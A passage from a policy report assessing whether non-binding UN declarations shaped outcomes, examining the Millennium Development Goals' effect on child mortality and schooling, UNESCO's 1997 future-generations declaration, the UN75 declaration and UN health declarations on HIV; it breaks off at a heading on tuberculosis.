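Governments knew that the Forum, which checks summit promises, had faults. In 2019 leaders at the first SDG Summit pledged an "ambitious and effective review" of its format, to be finished within a year. Beisheim followed the negotiations closely.

The pandemic interrupted the talks, and in August 2020 states adopted a brief resolution that mainly set the next year's theme and goals. They postponed most of the disputes to 2021, when they largely confirmed the existing arrangements. The main division set the European Union against the developing countries' group, China and Russia, over sovereignty, human rights, gender and money. Russia, China and many developing countries also wanted any single state to be able to exclude a campaign group from meetings.

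Governments disagreed over even small expenses. Mexico proposed more meeting days so that the Forum could discuss all 17 goals each year. The United States, Japan, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland strongly resisted paying for them. Among the main contributors, only Norway was at first willing to fund even one extra day, and it would have preferred to cancel a day of another meeting.

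At the next review, in 2024, states agreed only what Beisheim and Fritzsche (2026) describe as "the bare minimum" and called for a full review later. The Assembly completed that review in 2026 after five months of talks, according to IISD's *UNGA Completes 2026 Reviews of ECOSOC and HLPF* (2026). During the talks, Beisheim and Fritzsche asked for modest changes. They wanted independent experts to comment on national reviews, and UN staff in each country to help with the problems its review identified.

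The design view is right about the Forum's flaws, but it doesn't explain why states have kept them despite several chances to fix them and plenty of detailed proposals. The power view explains this better, although the resistance came from many countries, not only the strongest. When the Pact is reviewed in September 2028, the Forum will probably still have no budget of its own and no power to make recommendations to individual governments.

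### The goals in 2026

The world will miss most of the targets for 2030. The United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* has trend data for 139 of the 169 targets. Of these, 36 per cent are on track or making moderate progress, 49 per cent are moving too slowly and 15 per cent are below their 2015 level. *‘The World Knows What Must Be Done’* (Russell, 2026) cites research by the Sustainable Development Solutions Network that found fewer than one target in five on track. Much of the difference arises because the UN figure also counts moderate progress.

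Since 2015, nearly a billion people have gained access to safely managed drinking water, new HIV infections have fallen by about a third, and the share of people using the internet has risen from 40 to 74 per cent. But one person in ten still lives in extreme poverty, and none of the targets on gender equality is on track.

These figures don't show how much the goals contributed. Internet use, for instance, was already spreading quickly before 2015, while war and the pandemic could have reversed progress on some targets even if the goals were helping.

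### Slow effects or none

Defenders of the Forum can point first to how many governments take part. By the end of 2021, 176 countries had voluntarily presented 247 national reviews, and the number of reviews had passed 400 by 2026. The United States is one of very few states that have never presented one. Many cities now publish their own reviews, which Beisheim and Fritzsche consider a key achievement. Officials also learn from one another, particularly in informal sessions, where they can discuss failures more openly than in the main hall.

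Some governments have changed how they work. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that Italy and Saudi Arabia use the goals to coordinate their ministries, and that Brazil, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique use them to guide national budgets. It argues that such changes need time to affect the number of people with clean water or electricity. That is reasonable, since a better budget process in 2024 might not produce a working water system until the 2030s. But most of these examples are governments' own accounts, given to an audience they want to impress.

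Better statistics are the strongest evidence of an effect, though they help only if somebody acts on them. At least half of countries regularly produced data for 35 per cent of the goals' indicators in 2016, and for 69 per cent by 2025. UN statisticians replaced or dropped some indicators in 2020, which may account for part of the increase. Even so, few governments would have collected comparable figures on all these subjects without a common list.

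Four kinds of evidence could separate slow effects from none before any change shows up in the final targets:

1. Timing. Countries set up their coordinating offices in different years. If an office takes about five years to have an effect, progress should speed up about five years after each one opened. If progress does not follow the openings, or sped up before them, the offices probably made little difference.
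2. Neglected goals. A government that improves only what was in its plans before 2015 gives the goals little support. New spending on a subject it had previously ignored would be much better evidence.
3. Repeat reviews. More than 400 reviews from at most 193 UN members means about two each. Researchers can check whether a country's second review accounts for the promises and gaps in its first, and whether any policy it borrowed came from another country's presentation.
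4. Later studies. A new assessment with the same three categories, covering work published since 2021, should find many more changes in laws and budgets if talk was the first stage of action. If it finds mostly talk again, the case for slow effects will be much weaker.

Budgets are the best place to start, because governments must fund water systems well before water statistics improve. Researchers could compare Brazil, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique with similar countries that do not use the goals in budgeting. They could have first results ready by September 2027, when leaders meet to consider what should follow the goals after 2030.

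## Whether the Millennium Development Goals changed outcomes

Leaders of 189 countries adopted the Millennium Declaration at a UN summit in September 2000. The eight Millennium Development Goals came out of it and were forerunners of the Sustainable Development Goals. The Declaration is the standard example of a non-binding text that worked, because child deaths and extreme poverty fell substantially over the next fifteen years. How much credit it deserves depends on how much of this progress would have happened without it.

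### How the promises became targets

Most of the targets were older than the Declaration. In 1996 the OECD published a list of International Development Goals to shape its members' aid. *The Millennium Development Goals and Education* (Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues, 2019) reports that rich donors set these targets with little input from recipient countries and chose subjects that would appeal to people at home. Leaders then put several numerical targets into the Millennium Declaration, including halving extreme poverty and cutting the child death rate by two thirds by 2015. Officials settled the precise indicators and several of the broader goals at a World Bank conference in 2001. The final list was nearly identical to the donors' 1996 list.

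The eight goals covered poverty and hunger, primary education, gender equality, child mortality, maternal health, HIV and other diseases, the environment, and a "global partnership for development". Each goal had one or more targets, and most targets had indicators that statisticians could track. The education target was for all children to complete primary school by 2015, and its indicators were enrolment, completion and youth literacy. Only the eighth goal measured what donors gave, and its targets included no numbers.

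The Declaration also had chapters on peace and disarmament and on human rights and democracy. Leaders resolved to strive for the elimination of weapons of mass destruction and to uphold the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in full. None of this became a goal with a number and a deadline, probably because governments disagreed more about these subjects than about development and had fewer agreed statistics on them. People who say the Declaration worked usually mean its promises on development.

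### Which targets the world met

The table gives developing countries' results on the main targets, using figures from *Change of Pace* (McArthur and Rasmussen, 2017). The last column compares the pace of progress after 2000 with that in the 1990s.

| Target | Change since about 1990 | Met? | Faster after 2000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve extreme poverty | More than halved | Yes, early | Yes, in most regions |
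| Halve the share of people who are undernourished | 24 to 13 per cent | Narrowly missed | In the average country, but not in total |
| Primary school for all children | Large rise in completion | No | Yes |
| Equal schooling for girls | Near parity overall | Yes | Mostly, in primary schools |
| Cut child death rate by two thirds | 100 to 47 per 1,000 births | No | Yes, mainly in low-income countries |
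| Cut maternal death rate by three quarters | Fell by less than half | No | Yes, mainly in low-income countries |
| Halve the share without safe water | 30 to 11 per cent | Yes, easily | No |
| Halve the share without sanitation | 57 to 38 per cent | No | Hardly |
| Slow the loss of biodiversity by 2010 | Continued loss | No | No |

Whether a Millennium Development Goal target was met does not show whether progress sped up. The water target was met, but access kept growing at the pace of the 1990s. Child deaths fell much faster than before, although the child mortality target was missed. If every developing country had exactly met that target, another 9.6 million children would have lived, so coming closer to it would still have saved lives.

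The same problem affects judgements about single countries. *The impact of the worldwide Millennium Development Goals campaign* (Cha, 2017) compares Egypt with Senegal. Egypt cut its child death rate from 86 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 44 in 2000 and 21 in 2011, well ahead of the target, but it would also have reached 21 if the trend of the 1990s had continued. Senegal's rate fell only from 136 to 130 in the 1990s, then halved to 65 by 2011, when the old trend would have left it at about 124. Although Senegal was still behind schedule for its target in 2011, it had improved on its earlier trend far more than Egypt had.

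Cha attributes the whole difference between the trend and the result to the campaign for the Goals. This gives the campaign too much credit, because the difference also reflects everything else that changed in Senegal after 2000.

### How the baseline years change the answer

McArthur and Rasmussen's *Change of pace* (2018) gives the best-known estimate of what changed. For child and maternal deaths, they measured how fast each country's death rate was falling before the Goals, projected deaths to 2015 as if that pace had continued, and compared the projection with actual deaths.

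They did this with two baselines, the average trends from 1990 to 2000 and from 1996 to 2001. The second is usually a harder test because it leaves out the early 1990s, when progress was unusually slow. It also takes into account that few people referred to the Goals before 2002.

An invented country shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that 160 of every 1,000 children born there in 2000 die before the age of five. Give it the average rates of decline that McArthur and Rasmussen found in low-income countries: 2.0 per cent a year in 1990–2000, 3.2 per cent in 1996–2001 and 4.3 per cent after that. For simplicity, both projections start in 2000 and run for 15 years:

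- On the 1990–2000 trend, the rate in 2015 would be 160 × 0.980¹⁵, or about 118.
- On the 1996–2001 trend, it would be 160 × 0.968¹⁵, or about 98.
- The actual rate is 160 × 0.957¹⁵, or about 83.

If a million children are born in 2015, the first baseline implies that faster progress saved about 35,000 of them, and the second implies only about 15,000. Both calculations use the same actual history for the country.

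Neither baseline allows for a trend that was already speeding up. In this country the rate of decline was higher in the late 1990s than over the decade as a whole. If the rate would have kept rising to 4.3 per cent without the Goals, the Goals saved no lives there.

The estimate of additional children's lives saved ranges from 8.8 million to 17.3 million, depending on the baseline. Adding mothers and people with HIV or tuberculosis, McArthur and Rasmussen reach a total of 20.9 to 30.3 million. In the working paper, whose total is slightly different, about 8.7 million of the lives are people kept alive by HIV drugs, and 3.1 million come from assuming that tuberculosis deaths would have stayed at their 2001 level. Neither figure relies on a trend from before 2000. The HIV figure counts the whole benefit of treatment, as though poor countries would have gone without the drugs until 2015 without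 the Goals.

About two thirds of the additional lives saved were in sub-Saharan Africa. China and India together accounted for only about a fifth, contrary to critics who say they produced most of the gains. Child mortality fell faster after 2000 in 56 of 65 low-income countries, but in only 38 of 89 middle-income ones. Progress slowed in Latin America, though from a much better starting point.

At least 74 million more children finished primary school than if earlier trends had continued. Results for other basic needs were mixed. By 2015, about 99 million fewer people had safe water than if 1990s trends had continued, and at least 100 million more were undernourished, largely because progress slowed in China and India.

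Progress on environmental indicators did not systematically accelerate. Only 37 of 150 countries sped up the growth of their forests, and developing countries together lost more than 700,000 square kilometres of forest between 2000 and 2015. The annual loss was over 40 per cent smaller than in the 1990s, but this was due more to a few large countries than to any general change.

The working paper discloses that McArthur had managed the UN Millennium Project, which advised Annan on how to achieve the Goals. It also states that it does not test whether the Goals caused the changes.

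### Improvements that began before the Declaration

A declaration adopted in September 2000 can't have caused a change that began in 1997, so Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, tried to find the year in which progress on each indicator changed pace. He fitted a line to the 1990 to 2010 data for each of 19 MDG indicators, allowing the line to change slope or level once. He tried every year from 1992 to 2008 as the breaking point and kept the one that fitted best.

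Across developing countries as a whole, progress sped up on seven indicators, six of them in 2000 or earlier: output per worker in 1996, HIV prevalence in 1997, infant mortality and total aid in 1999, and child mortality and tuberculosis in 2000. The seventh, the burden of debt payments, began to improve faster in 2001. Removing countries with an unusually large influence on the results changed some details but not the general pattern.

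Friedman's explanation is that the Goals brought together subjects that governments and UN agencies were already working on. The World Summit for Children set ten-year targets for children's health, nutrition and education in 1990. Another conference that year started a campaign for basic education, and UN agencies and the World Bank launched a malaria partnership in 1998. This earlier work weakens the case for the Millennium Declaration more than the case for declarations in general, since the 1990 targets also came from a non-binding summit text. Those earlier texts may have contributed to the improvement, but that claim needs the same test.

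Friedman also looked at nine indicators outside the Goals, such as food production, military spending and lung cancer deaths. Only one, household consumption, sped up. These comparisons are weak, as he acknowledges, because he had to choose indicators mainly by what data were available.

Many of the yearly figures are estimates that statisticians filled in between surveys, so it is hard to tell whether a change happened in 1999 or 2001. The study also leaves out maternal mortality, hunger and primary school completion because of gaps in the data.

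McArthur and Rasmussen object that when progress starts to speed up matters less than how fast it becomes. If progress began to accelerate in 1995 and reached twice its old pace by 2005, Friedman's method could date the whole change to 1995. They also think HIV prevalence is the wrong measure. Treatment keeps infected people alive, so it can raise the share of the population with HIV while saving millions of lives.

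The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In the average African country, the child death rate fell by 1.2 per cent a year in 1990–2000, by 2.1 per cent in 1996–2001 and by 4.1 per cent in 2001–2015. The decline began to speed up before the Declaration and sped up much more afterwards. The Goals may have helped to sustain this acceleration, a possibility that Friedman accepts, or it might have continued without them.

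### Economic growth as a rival explanation

Many poor countries' economies also grew quickly after 2000. French (2016), in *Did the Millennium Development Goals Change Trends in Child Mortality?*, argues that this "coincidental burst of economic growth" explains why child deaths fell faster. His summary of the same title for the IEA, a free-market think tank in London, describes the results for 129 developing countries. He found that income per person clearly mattered, but that public health spending and vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which grew faster after 2000, did not cause the fall in child deaths. Growth in private health spending, measles vaccination, and access to water and sanitation did not speed up.

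McArthur and Rasmussen reply that anyone who credits growth must explain why it produced such different results for child deaths, schooling and water. This is a fair challenge. One possible explanation is that a family with more money can buy food and medicine within weeks but can't build a sewer.

A bigger weakness is that the health measures in French's summary omit mosquito nets and HIV drugs, two of the largest changes of the period. Malaria deaths in developing countries fell from 841,000 in 2000 to 466,000 in 2013, and higher incomes alone are unlikely to explain that fall. But McArthur and Rasmussen estimate that malaria accounted for only about a tenth of the additional child lives saved in 2013, so economic growth could still have played a large part in the overall gains.

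### What governments did about the target for schools

Education allows a different kind of test, because the Goals had a target for primary schooling but none for secondary. If targets change what governments do, primary enrolment should have grown faster than secondary enrolment after 2000.

Bisbee and colleagues model a leader who divides a fixed budget among primary schools, secondary schools and favours for supporters. The Goals add a reward, such as aid or prestige, for getting primary schooling above a set level. Governments already above that level change nothing, and those too far below it ignore the target because reaching it would cost too much. Those in between raise primary schooling to the required level and cut secondary schooling to help pay for it. The model predicts the biggest shift in secretive autocracies, which start with fewer schools and face less pressure from voters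 over how to divide the money.

The researchers then looked at enrolment in 114 countries from 1980 to 2010. Primary enrolment grew faster after 2000 and rose relative to secondary enrolment, especially where governments were less accountable. Whether democracy or openness with data explained this difference varied between tests. They conclude that governments shifted effort towards what the Goals measured.

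The evidence that secondary schools lost out is weaker. When the researchers tested secondary and higher enrolment separately, they found no clear change after 2000. Secondary schooling fell behind primary, but that doesn't show that governments cut it. The researchers make no causal claim about the Goals. Several African governments abolished primary school fees around this time, which would widen the gap whether or not the Goals prompted them.

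A shift towards primary schools wouldn't necessarily be harmful either. Some governments had favoured secondary schools to serve a small elite, and children can't go to secondary school without finishing primary school. But the study suggests that numerical targets have a drawback that a count of targets met would not show.

### Aid, debt relief, disease funds and domestic politics

The Goals could have changed outcomes only through somebody's money or decisions, and aid is the obvious candidate. Friedman reports that donor spending on population programmes was nearly five times as high in 2009 as in 1999, although total aid had started to rise faster before the Declaration. Bisbee and colleagues found that aid for primary education grew after 2000, especially in countries with low enrolment, as one would expect if donors were following the targets. But this aid did not explain the rise in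 enrolment.

Debt relief fits the timing better. Friedman suggests that the Goals helped build support for the 2002 Monterrey conference on paying for development, where the United States and the European Union made new commitments on debt. However, the main relief programme for poor countries dates from 1996, and 22 countries were already benefiting by the end of 2000. Lower debt payments also help people only if governments spend the savings well, and these studies do not trace how the savings were spent.

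The link between money and lives saved is much clearer for disease funds. In 2000 only seven developing countries had more than 5 per cent of people with HIV on treatment. By 2015 more than 15 million people in developing countries were receiving it. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and a separate American programme supported much of the expansion. AIDS deaths in Africa fell from 1.6 million in 2005 to 800,000 in 2015.

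It is less clear whether the Goals led to that money. The original HIV target was to stop the spread of the virus and did not mention treatment. States added a treatment target only at the 2005 World Summit, when the big programmes were already running. According to Bisbee and colleagues, the United States held out when most other donors' aid agencies endorsed the Goals. It still became a leading funder of treatment, and its programme would probably have existed without the Goals.

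There is less evidence on domestic politics. Bisbee and colleagues think domestic politics may matter more for schooling than aid does, since the response varied with how accountable governments were. They also cite Alice Evans's research in Zambia, which found that the maternal health goal changed what officials and politicians regarded as success. This is the process the growth view describes, but evidence from one country is weak support for a worldwide claim.

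### How much credit the Goals deserve

Progress on child survival, HIV treatment and primary schooling sped up in the poorest countries, and these gains went well beyond China and India. Some of the acceleration began in the late 1990s, before the goals were adopted. Water and sanitation had numerical targets with the same 2015 deadline, but progress on them hardly changed pace, so setting a target and a deadline was not enough to speed up progress.

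Health stood apart because it also had new medicines, organisations with money to distribute, and donors who wanted to pay. The design view can explain this if design includes an owner and a budget as well as a target. The power view can explain it too, because donors had already chosen nearly the same goals themselves in 1996.

None of these studies shows how many of the 20.9 to 30.3 million lives were saved by the Goals. Even the lower figure is almost certainly too high, because it includes the full benefit of HIV treatment and of anything else that went better after 2000. It is also unlikely that the Goals saved no lives, since donors moved education aid towards countries that were far from the target, and primary enrolment grew faster than the kinds of schooling the Goals did not measure. Most plausibly, the Goals saved some lives by helping to sustain and direct an effort that had begun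 before them.

Researchers can narrow the range this far only because they could measure outcomes every year. Children are born, start school and fall ill every year in every country, so there were trends to compare before and after 2000. Even these figures are rough. In 2010 the UN estimated the 2009 child death rate in developing countries at 66 per 1,000 births, and by 2015 it had revised that estimate to 58. Only 36 countries had enough data on extreme poverty to compare progress before and after the Goals.

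The yearly figures also let ministers and donors see which countries were falling behind while there was still time to act. A pledge to prevent a rare disaster offers no such warning, because almost every year passes without one whether or not governments keep their promise.

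## Declarations of principle: UNESCO in 1997 and the UN's 75th anniversary

The Millennium Development Goals had numerical targets and deadlines, and statisticians tracked progress every year. UNESCO's 1997 declaration on future generations has no targets or deadlines. Its articles describe what people alive today owe to people not yet born, but make nobody responsible for putting this into practice. The UN75 declaration of 2020 also consists mostly of principles, but it includes one request with a deadline, which led to the Pact for the Future four years later. According to the growth view, such principles will eventually matter, while according to the design view, they will have no effect unless someone is responsible for carrying them out.

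### How rights became responsibilities

The 1997 declaration grew out of a campaign for rights. The French ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau initiated a Bill of Rights for Future Generations, which three American academics drafted in the 1970s. The draft reached the UN Secretary-General, but the General Assembly did not adopt it, according to *Origen del concepto de generaciones futuras en el derecho internacional*, a history by Saruwatari Zavala, a researcher at Mexico's human rights commission. The draft became a petition, with more than four million signatures by her account and nine million according to the Cousteau Society's *Right of future generations*.

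In February 1994, 32 specialists, including Cousteau, met in Tenerife with UNESCO's sponsorship and wrote a declaration of the human rights of future generations. Members of UNESCO's Executive Board then asked whether these rights were legal or moral, and whether they belonged to individuals or to groups.

The main objection to rights for future generations, which Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon later set out in *Intergenerational solidarity and the needs of future generations* (2013), is that people who do not exist cannot possess anything, including rights. He also cited an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. If a country chooses coal over solar power, people will live in different places, meet different partners and have children at different times. After a century, the people alive will not be the ones who would have lived under the other policy. They can't complain that the choice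 made them worse off, since without it they would never have been born. One reply is that people can have a duty even if nobody holds a matching right.

Some UNESCO members similarly asked to replace "rights" with "interests and needs", and the drafters switched from the rights of future generations to the responsibilities of present ones. Members also suggested a declaration instead of a binding text.

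A draft that UNESCO sent to governments in January 1997 still provided for a body to help put the declaration into effect. Fifteen governments had replied by early April, among them China, Cuba, Finland and Russia. All fifteen wanted UNESCO to adopt a declaration, but Saruwatari Zavala reports reservations about the proposed body. The final text left it out, so the lack of anyone responsible for the declaration was deliberate.

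### What UNESCO's members agreed

In UNESCO's *Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations* (1997), the first article makes present generations responsible for fully safeguarding the needs and interests of present and future ones. The next ten apply this to particular subjects:

- Future generations should be free to choose their own political, economic and social systems (Article 2).
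- Present generations should strive for the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind" (Article 3) and leave an Earth that human activity will not irreversibly damage (Article 4).
- They should consider what major projects could do to future generations before going ahead with them (Article 5).
- They should protect the human genome, biodiversity and cultural heritage, and spare future generations war (Articles 6 to 9).
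- They should use resources prudently to fight poverty, and do nothing that would lead to discrimination in the future (Articles 10 and 11).

It is hard to say what a government would have to do to break most of these articles. The article on major projects is the most specific, but many countries already had laws requiring environmental impact assessments.

Under Article 12, on implementation, states, UN bodies, campaign groups, companies and individuals "should assume their full responsibilities" for promoting the declaration's ideals, which gives them all the same vague task. Only UNESCO has a task of its own, to spread the text as widely as possible and raise public awareness. It published the declaration in six languages, so it at least took the formal step that members had asked for. The second test of follow-through does not apply, because members created no body. They also set no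 review date and did not ask governments to report, so anyone looking for changes in national policy has to search country by country.

### Who has used it since

UNESCO has cited the declaration in later texts. It appears in a long list in the preamble to UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights* (2005), and it comes first in the preamble to UNESCO's *Declaration of Ethical Principles in relation to Climate Change* (2017). The climate declaration has the same weakness as the 1997 one, because members recommended that states "consider" its principles and again left promotion to UNESCO.

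In May 2023 the heads of the UN's agencies endorsed its *Common Principles on Future Generations* (2023), which name UNESCO's 1997 declaration as a foundation. The principles describe future generations as "rights holders", an idea UNESCO's members had avoided in the 1990s. Agency heads could go further than governments had because the principles guide only the UN's own staff.

Courts are a more important test, because a ruling can force a government to act. Secretary-General Guterres wrote in the UN policy brief *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023) that judges increasingly protect the interests of future generations, especially in cases about the environment and nuclear testing. But two of the best-known rulings rest on national constitutions. In 1993, four years before UNESCO's declaration, the Philippine Supreme Court let children sue on behalf of unborn generations. Germany's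 Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that part of the country's climate law was inadequate, relying partly on a constitutional article from 1994.

National institutions are also hard to credit to the declaration. Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993, and Canada created a commissioner for sustainable development in 1995, both before the declaration. Israel and Hungary created theirs after 1997, but Ban's 2013 report mentions UNESCO's text in only one sentence and does not connect it to either country's decision.

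The Israeli and Hungarian examples also show that assigning responsibility to a specific office is not enough. Israel's commissioner for future generations, a post created in 2001, could demand information from state agencies and in effect delay bills while preparing an opinion on them. Parliament disbanded the commission in 2007. Hungary's commissioner, who could investigate complaints and enter property, started work in 2008. Four years later, the government merged the separate office into a general human rights office.

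### The high commissioner that states dropped

Campaigners tried to get future generations an official representative at the UN during the talks for Rio+20 in 2012. Youth groups and a coalition called the Alliance for Future Generations led the push for a high commissioner, who would give early warnings, advise governments and help set the international agenda. Governments weakened the proposal in stages:

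1. In the first draft, in January, they would "further consider" an ombudsperson or high commissioner for future generations, according to Mason and Scheeberger (2012), in *After Rio+20*.
2. By late May the post had become a "High-Level Representative for Sustainable Development and Future Generations", probably inside an existing UN agency, according to Global Issues' *Activists Call for Creation of High Commissioner for Future Generations at Rio+20* (2012).
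3. On 2 June the developing countries' group wanted to delete the paragraph and the United States had reservations, while the European Union and Mexico supported it. Their positions appear in a draft of the United Nations' *The Future We Want* (2012).
4. In mid-June Brazil, the host, took over the talks and issued a text without the post, as the campaigner Vincent (2012) reported from Rio.

In the end, leaders invited the Secretary-General to present a report on the needs of future generations. Representatives of women's and youth groups complained at the conference about the lack of a commissioner, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–22 June 2012* (2012).

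The draft of 2 June does not give the developing countries' reasons. In the same draft they opposed a strong periodic review of each state's actions, so they may have seen the representative as another way for outsiders to examine their policies. If so, the negotiators' decision to put the post inside an existing agency, rather than keep it independent, was not enough to reassure them.

Ban's report came out in August 2013 and offered four options: a high commissioner, a special envoy with a smaller staff, a regular item on the agenda of the High-level Political Forum, and better coordination among UN agencies. Even the high commissioner would have been fairly weak, with no field offices and only voluntary reports from governments. Ban suggested that the Forum consider the options in 2014.

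Only coordination among agencies made any progress, according to Guterres's brief. This option required the least from governments, which fits the pattern of 2005, when states mostly kept the promises that the Assembly could carry out itself. But that pattern doesn't explain why there was no envoy, since Secretaries-General appoint envoys regularly and Ban already had one for youth. An envoy for future generations probably also needed a Secretary-General willing to put political effort into the post.

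### One request among twelve commitments

Leaders marked the UN's 75th anniversary by adopting the UN75 declaration on 21 September 2020, at a meeting held largely by video because of the pandemic. They made twelve commitments, including to leave no one behind, protect the planet, prevent conflicts, listen to young people and be prepared for future crises. The declaration gave none of these commitments a new target, a deadline or a responsible official.

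In the declaration, leaders also asked the Secretary-General to report with recommendations before the Assembly's session closed in September 2021. Guterres published *Our Common Agenda* on 10 September, a few days before the deadline. He arranged his proposals under the twelve commitments, which had no follow-up of their own.

The report's proposals on future generations trace back to a single phrase in the declaration, in which leaders promised to strengthen "global governance for the common future of present and coming generations". The wording was a compromise, reached after several governments, including those of India, the United Kingdom and the United States, objected to an earlier version because it resembled a slogan of the Chinese Communist Party. Guterres nevertheless presented his proposals as a response to that promise. A vague phrase can thus help an official who is looking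 for a mandate, even if the negotiators were mainly trying to settle a different argument.

States discussed *Our Common Agenda* at more than 26 Assembly meetings. They disliked Guterres's idea of turning the idle Trusteeship Council into a forum for future generations, which he dropped, but were more receptive to a declaration. Diplomats from Fiji and the Netherlands led talks on its contents from June to September 2022, and leaders adopted the Declaration on Future Generations at the 2024 summit. In his brief, Guterres had also asked for a standing forum, warning that anything less risked more "strong rhetoric not backed by any practical means of implementation". The proposal for an envoy also returned. Two weeks after the summit, a senior UN official announced that Guterres would create the post, according to the World Federalist Movement-Institute for Global Policy's *UN Representative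 Guy Ryder announces in Hamburg that the Secretary-General will establish*.

It is tempting to conclude that a request with an owner and a date achieved more than twelve commitments without either. The comparison with Rio+20 makes this less certain. In 2012 leaders also asked a Secretary-General for a report, and he delivered it, yet little happened for the next eight years. Three things were different after 2020:

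- The subject was wider. Ban's report concerned only future generations, and the developing countries' group had recently opposed even considering a representative for them. Guterres could combine it with peace, development finance and digital technology, so most governments had something to gain from further talks.
- Guterres proposed a summit, which gave diplomats a text to negotiate and a date by which to finish it. Ban had asked a weak forum to consider some options.
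- Guterres wanted the project. He was about to begin a second term and would probably have put forward a programme of this kind anyway, though without the leaders' request it would have been easier for governments to ignore.

The request therefore seems to have helped, but mostly because the official who received it was keen to use it.

### A forgotten text, or a source for later ones

The best evidence that UNESCO's declaration mattered is in Guterres's brief. He proposed that the new declaration build on Articles 1 and 2 to recognise the needs, interests and freedom of choice of future generations, and on Articles 3, 4 and 5 to commit to the continued existence of humanity. He made this proposal 26 years after UNESCO's members had agreed on those articles, which is the slow influence that the growth view predicts.

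However, drafters in 2023 had plenty of other wording available. The brief's partial list of international texts that mention future generations has about 50 entries, and about half of them are older than UNESCO's declaration. One entry covers 394 General Assembly resolutions going back to 1961. If UNESCO had never adopted its declaration, negotiators in 2024 would probably have found similar language elsewhere. They might have paid less attention to human survival, since Guterres drew on the 1997 text most directly for that subject.

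The same General Conference also adopted a declaration on the human genome in November 1997, and members assigned an existing committee of bioethics experts to advise on its follow-up. The UN General Assembly endorsed the genome declaration in 1998. UNESCO's members adopted further declarations on genetic data in 2003 and on bioethics in 2005, the latter after the committee had studied its feasibility. The future generations declaration had no such committee and no comparable series of successors.

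This supports the design view, but not conclusively. Scientists had announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, and governments urgently wanted rules on genetics. They were under no such pressure over people not yet born, which may be why they gave only the genome declaration a committee. Most of that declaration's successors were also just declarations, so even a working committee doesn't guarantee that states will change their laws.

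UNESCO's declaration was not forgotten, but the clearest evidence of its use is that people drew on it to write other declarations and principles. If the growth view is right, laws, rulings or agencies that trace back to the declaration should have appeared by 2022, allowing the 25 years suggested earlier. The examples in the two Secretaries-General's reports do not show that they did. Researchers could test this by checking whether officials and legislators cited the declaration when they prepared the Israeli law of 2001, the Hungarian law of 2008 and the Welsh law of 2015. If they did so for at least two of the three, the growth view would be much better supported.

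The declaration's 30th anniversary is in November 2027. UNESCO's members could use it to ask governments what they have done to carry out the declaration, but the members will more likely hold a commemorative event and adopt another text that recalls the first.

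## UN declarations on health threats

The General Assembly has adopted more than a dozen declarations on health since 2001. They are easier to compare than broad summit outcomes because the same states wrote similar texts about different threats, and because the World Health Organization (WHO) and other agencies publish figures on most of the results.

| Threat and texts | Main promise | Number and date? | Who reports | Money that followed | Result |
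|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, 2001 to 2021 | Pay for prevention and, later, treatment | Yes | Governments, through UNAIDS | A great deal | Treatment close to target, prevention far off |
| Tuberculosis, 2018 and 2023 | Treat 40 million people by 2022; spend $22 billion a year by 2027 | Yes | WHO, every year | Little more than before | Slow decline; most targets missed |
| Non-communicable diseases, 2011 to 2025 | Prevent early deaths | Few before 2025 | WHO and the Secretary-General | Very little aid | Slow decline |
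| Drug-resistant infections, 2016 and 2024 | National plans; from 2024, 10 per cent fewer deaths by 2030 | Only from 2024 | Four international agencies | Little | Many plans, few of them funded |
| Pandemics, 2023 and 2026 | Better preparation | Only for the next meeting | The Secretary-General | Little that traces to the texts | Review held; consensus lost |

### Why HIV stands out

In the Declaration of Commitment on HIV/AIDS of June 2001, states promised to raise yearly spending on the epidemic in poorer countries to between $7 billion and $10 billion by 2005. They also promised to cut infection among young people by a quarter by 2010 and to halve the share of infants infected. Governments would report their progress to UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on the disease. Spending reached about $8 billion in 2005, which met the funding target.

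Drug prices, activism and funding were also changing at the time. Combination treatment cost $10,000 or more per patient per year in 2000, and in February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered it for $350. People with HIV had organised in rich and poor countries, and in April 2001 protests helped persuade 39 drug companies to drop a lawsuit against South Africa over cheaper medicines. That month Annan called for a global fund of $7 billion to $10 billion a year. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria opened in January 2002, pooling donors' money to pay for programmes that countries propose. A year later President George W. Bush announced PEPFAR, a five-year, $15 billion American programme.

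Three of these four began before the declaration, and the fourth owed more to American politics, where evangelical Christians and AIDS activists both lobbied for it. The declaration probably helped the Global Fund most. States endorsed Annan's proposal and his spending figure, which made it harder for donors to abandon the idea. But the United States had already pledged $200 million in May, so the fund would most likely have opened anyway, perhaps later or on a smaller scale.

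Unlike HIV, malaria had no special session of the Assembly in those years, yet international funding for it rose from less than $100 million in 2000 to about $1.7 billion in 2010. Part of that money came through the Global Fund, so the HIV declaration may have contributed a little to the increase. Even so, the increase suggests that donors were ready to spend much more on infectious diseases in general.

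In the 2011 HIV declaration, states promised to have 15 million people on treatment by 2015. About 6.6 million people in poorer countries were on treatment at the end of 2010, roughly 1.4 million more than a year earlier. Five more years at that pace would have brought the total to about 13.6 million (6.6 + 5 × 1.4). The target was therefore only about a tenth above the existing trend, and the world met it. This looks like the easy promise that the power view predicts, although donors had to pay more each year to sustain even that trend, because every extra patient needs drugs for life.

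In 2016 states set harder HIV targets for 2020. About 27.5 million people were receiving treatment in 2020, close to the promised 30 million, but there were about 1.5 million new infections that year, against a target of fewer than 500,000. Both targets had the same reporting system and campaigners. But donors can buy drugs, whereas preventing infections often requires governments to change how they treat sex workers, gay men and people who inject drugs, and many governments refuse. Russia and three other states voted against the next declaration, in 2021, largely because of its language about these groups.

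Reliance on a few donors also makes HIV services vulnerable. The United States supplied close to three quarters of donor governments' money for HIV, and none of the five declarations obliged it to continue. When it froze foreign aid in January 2025, clinics in many countries had to cut services.

### Tuberculosis: the targets without the money

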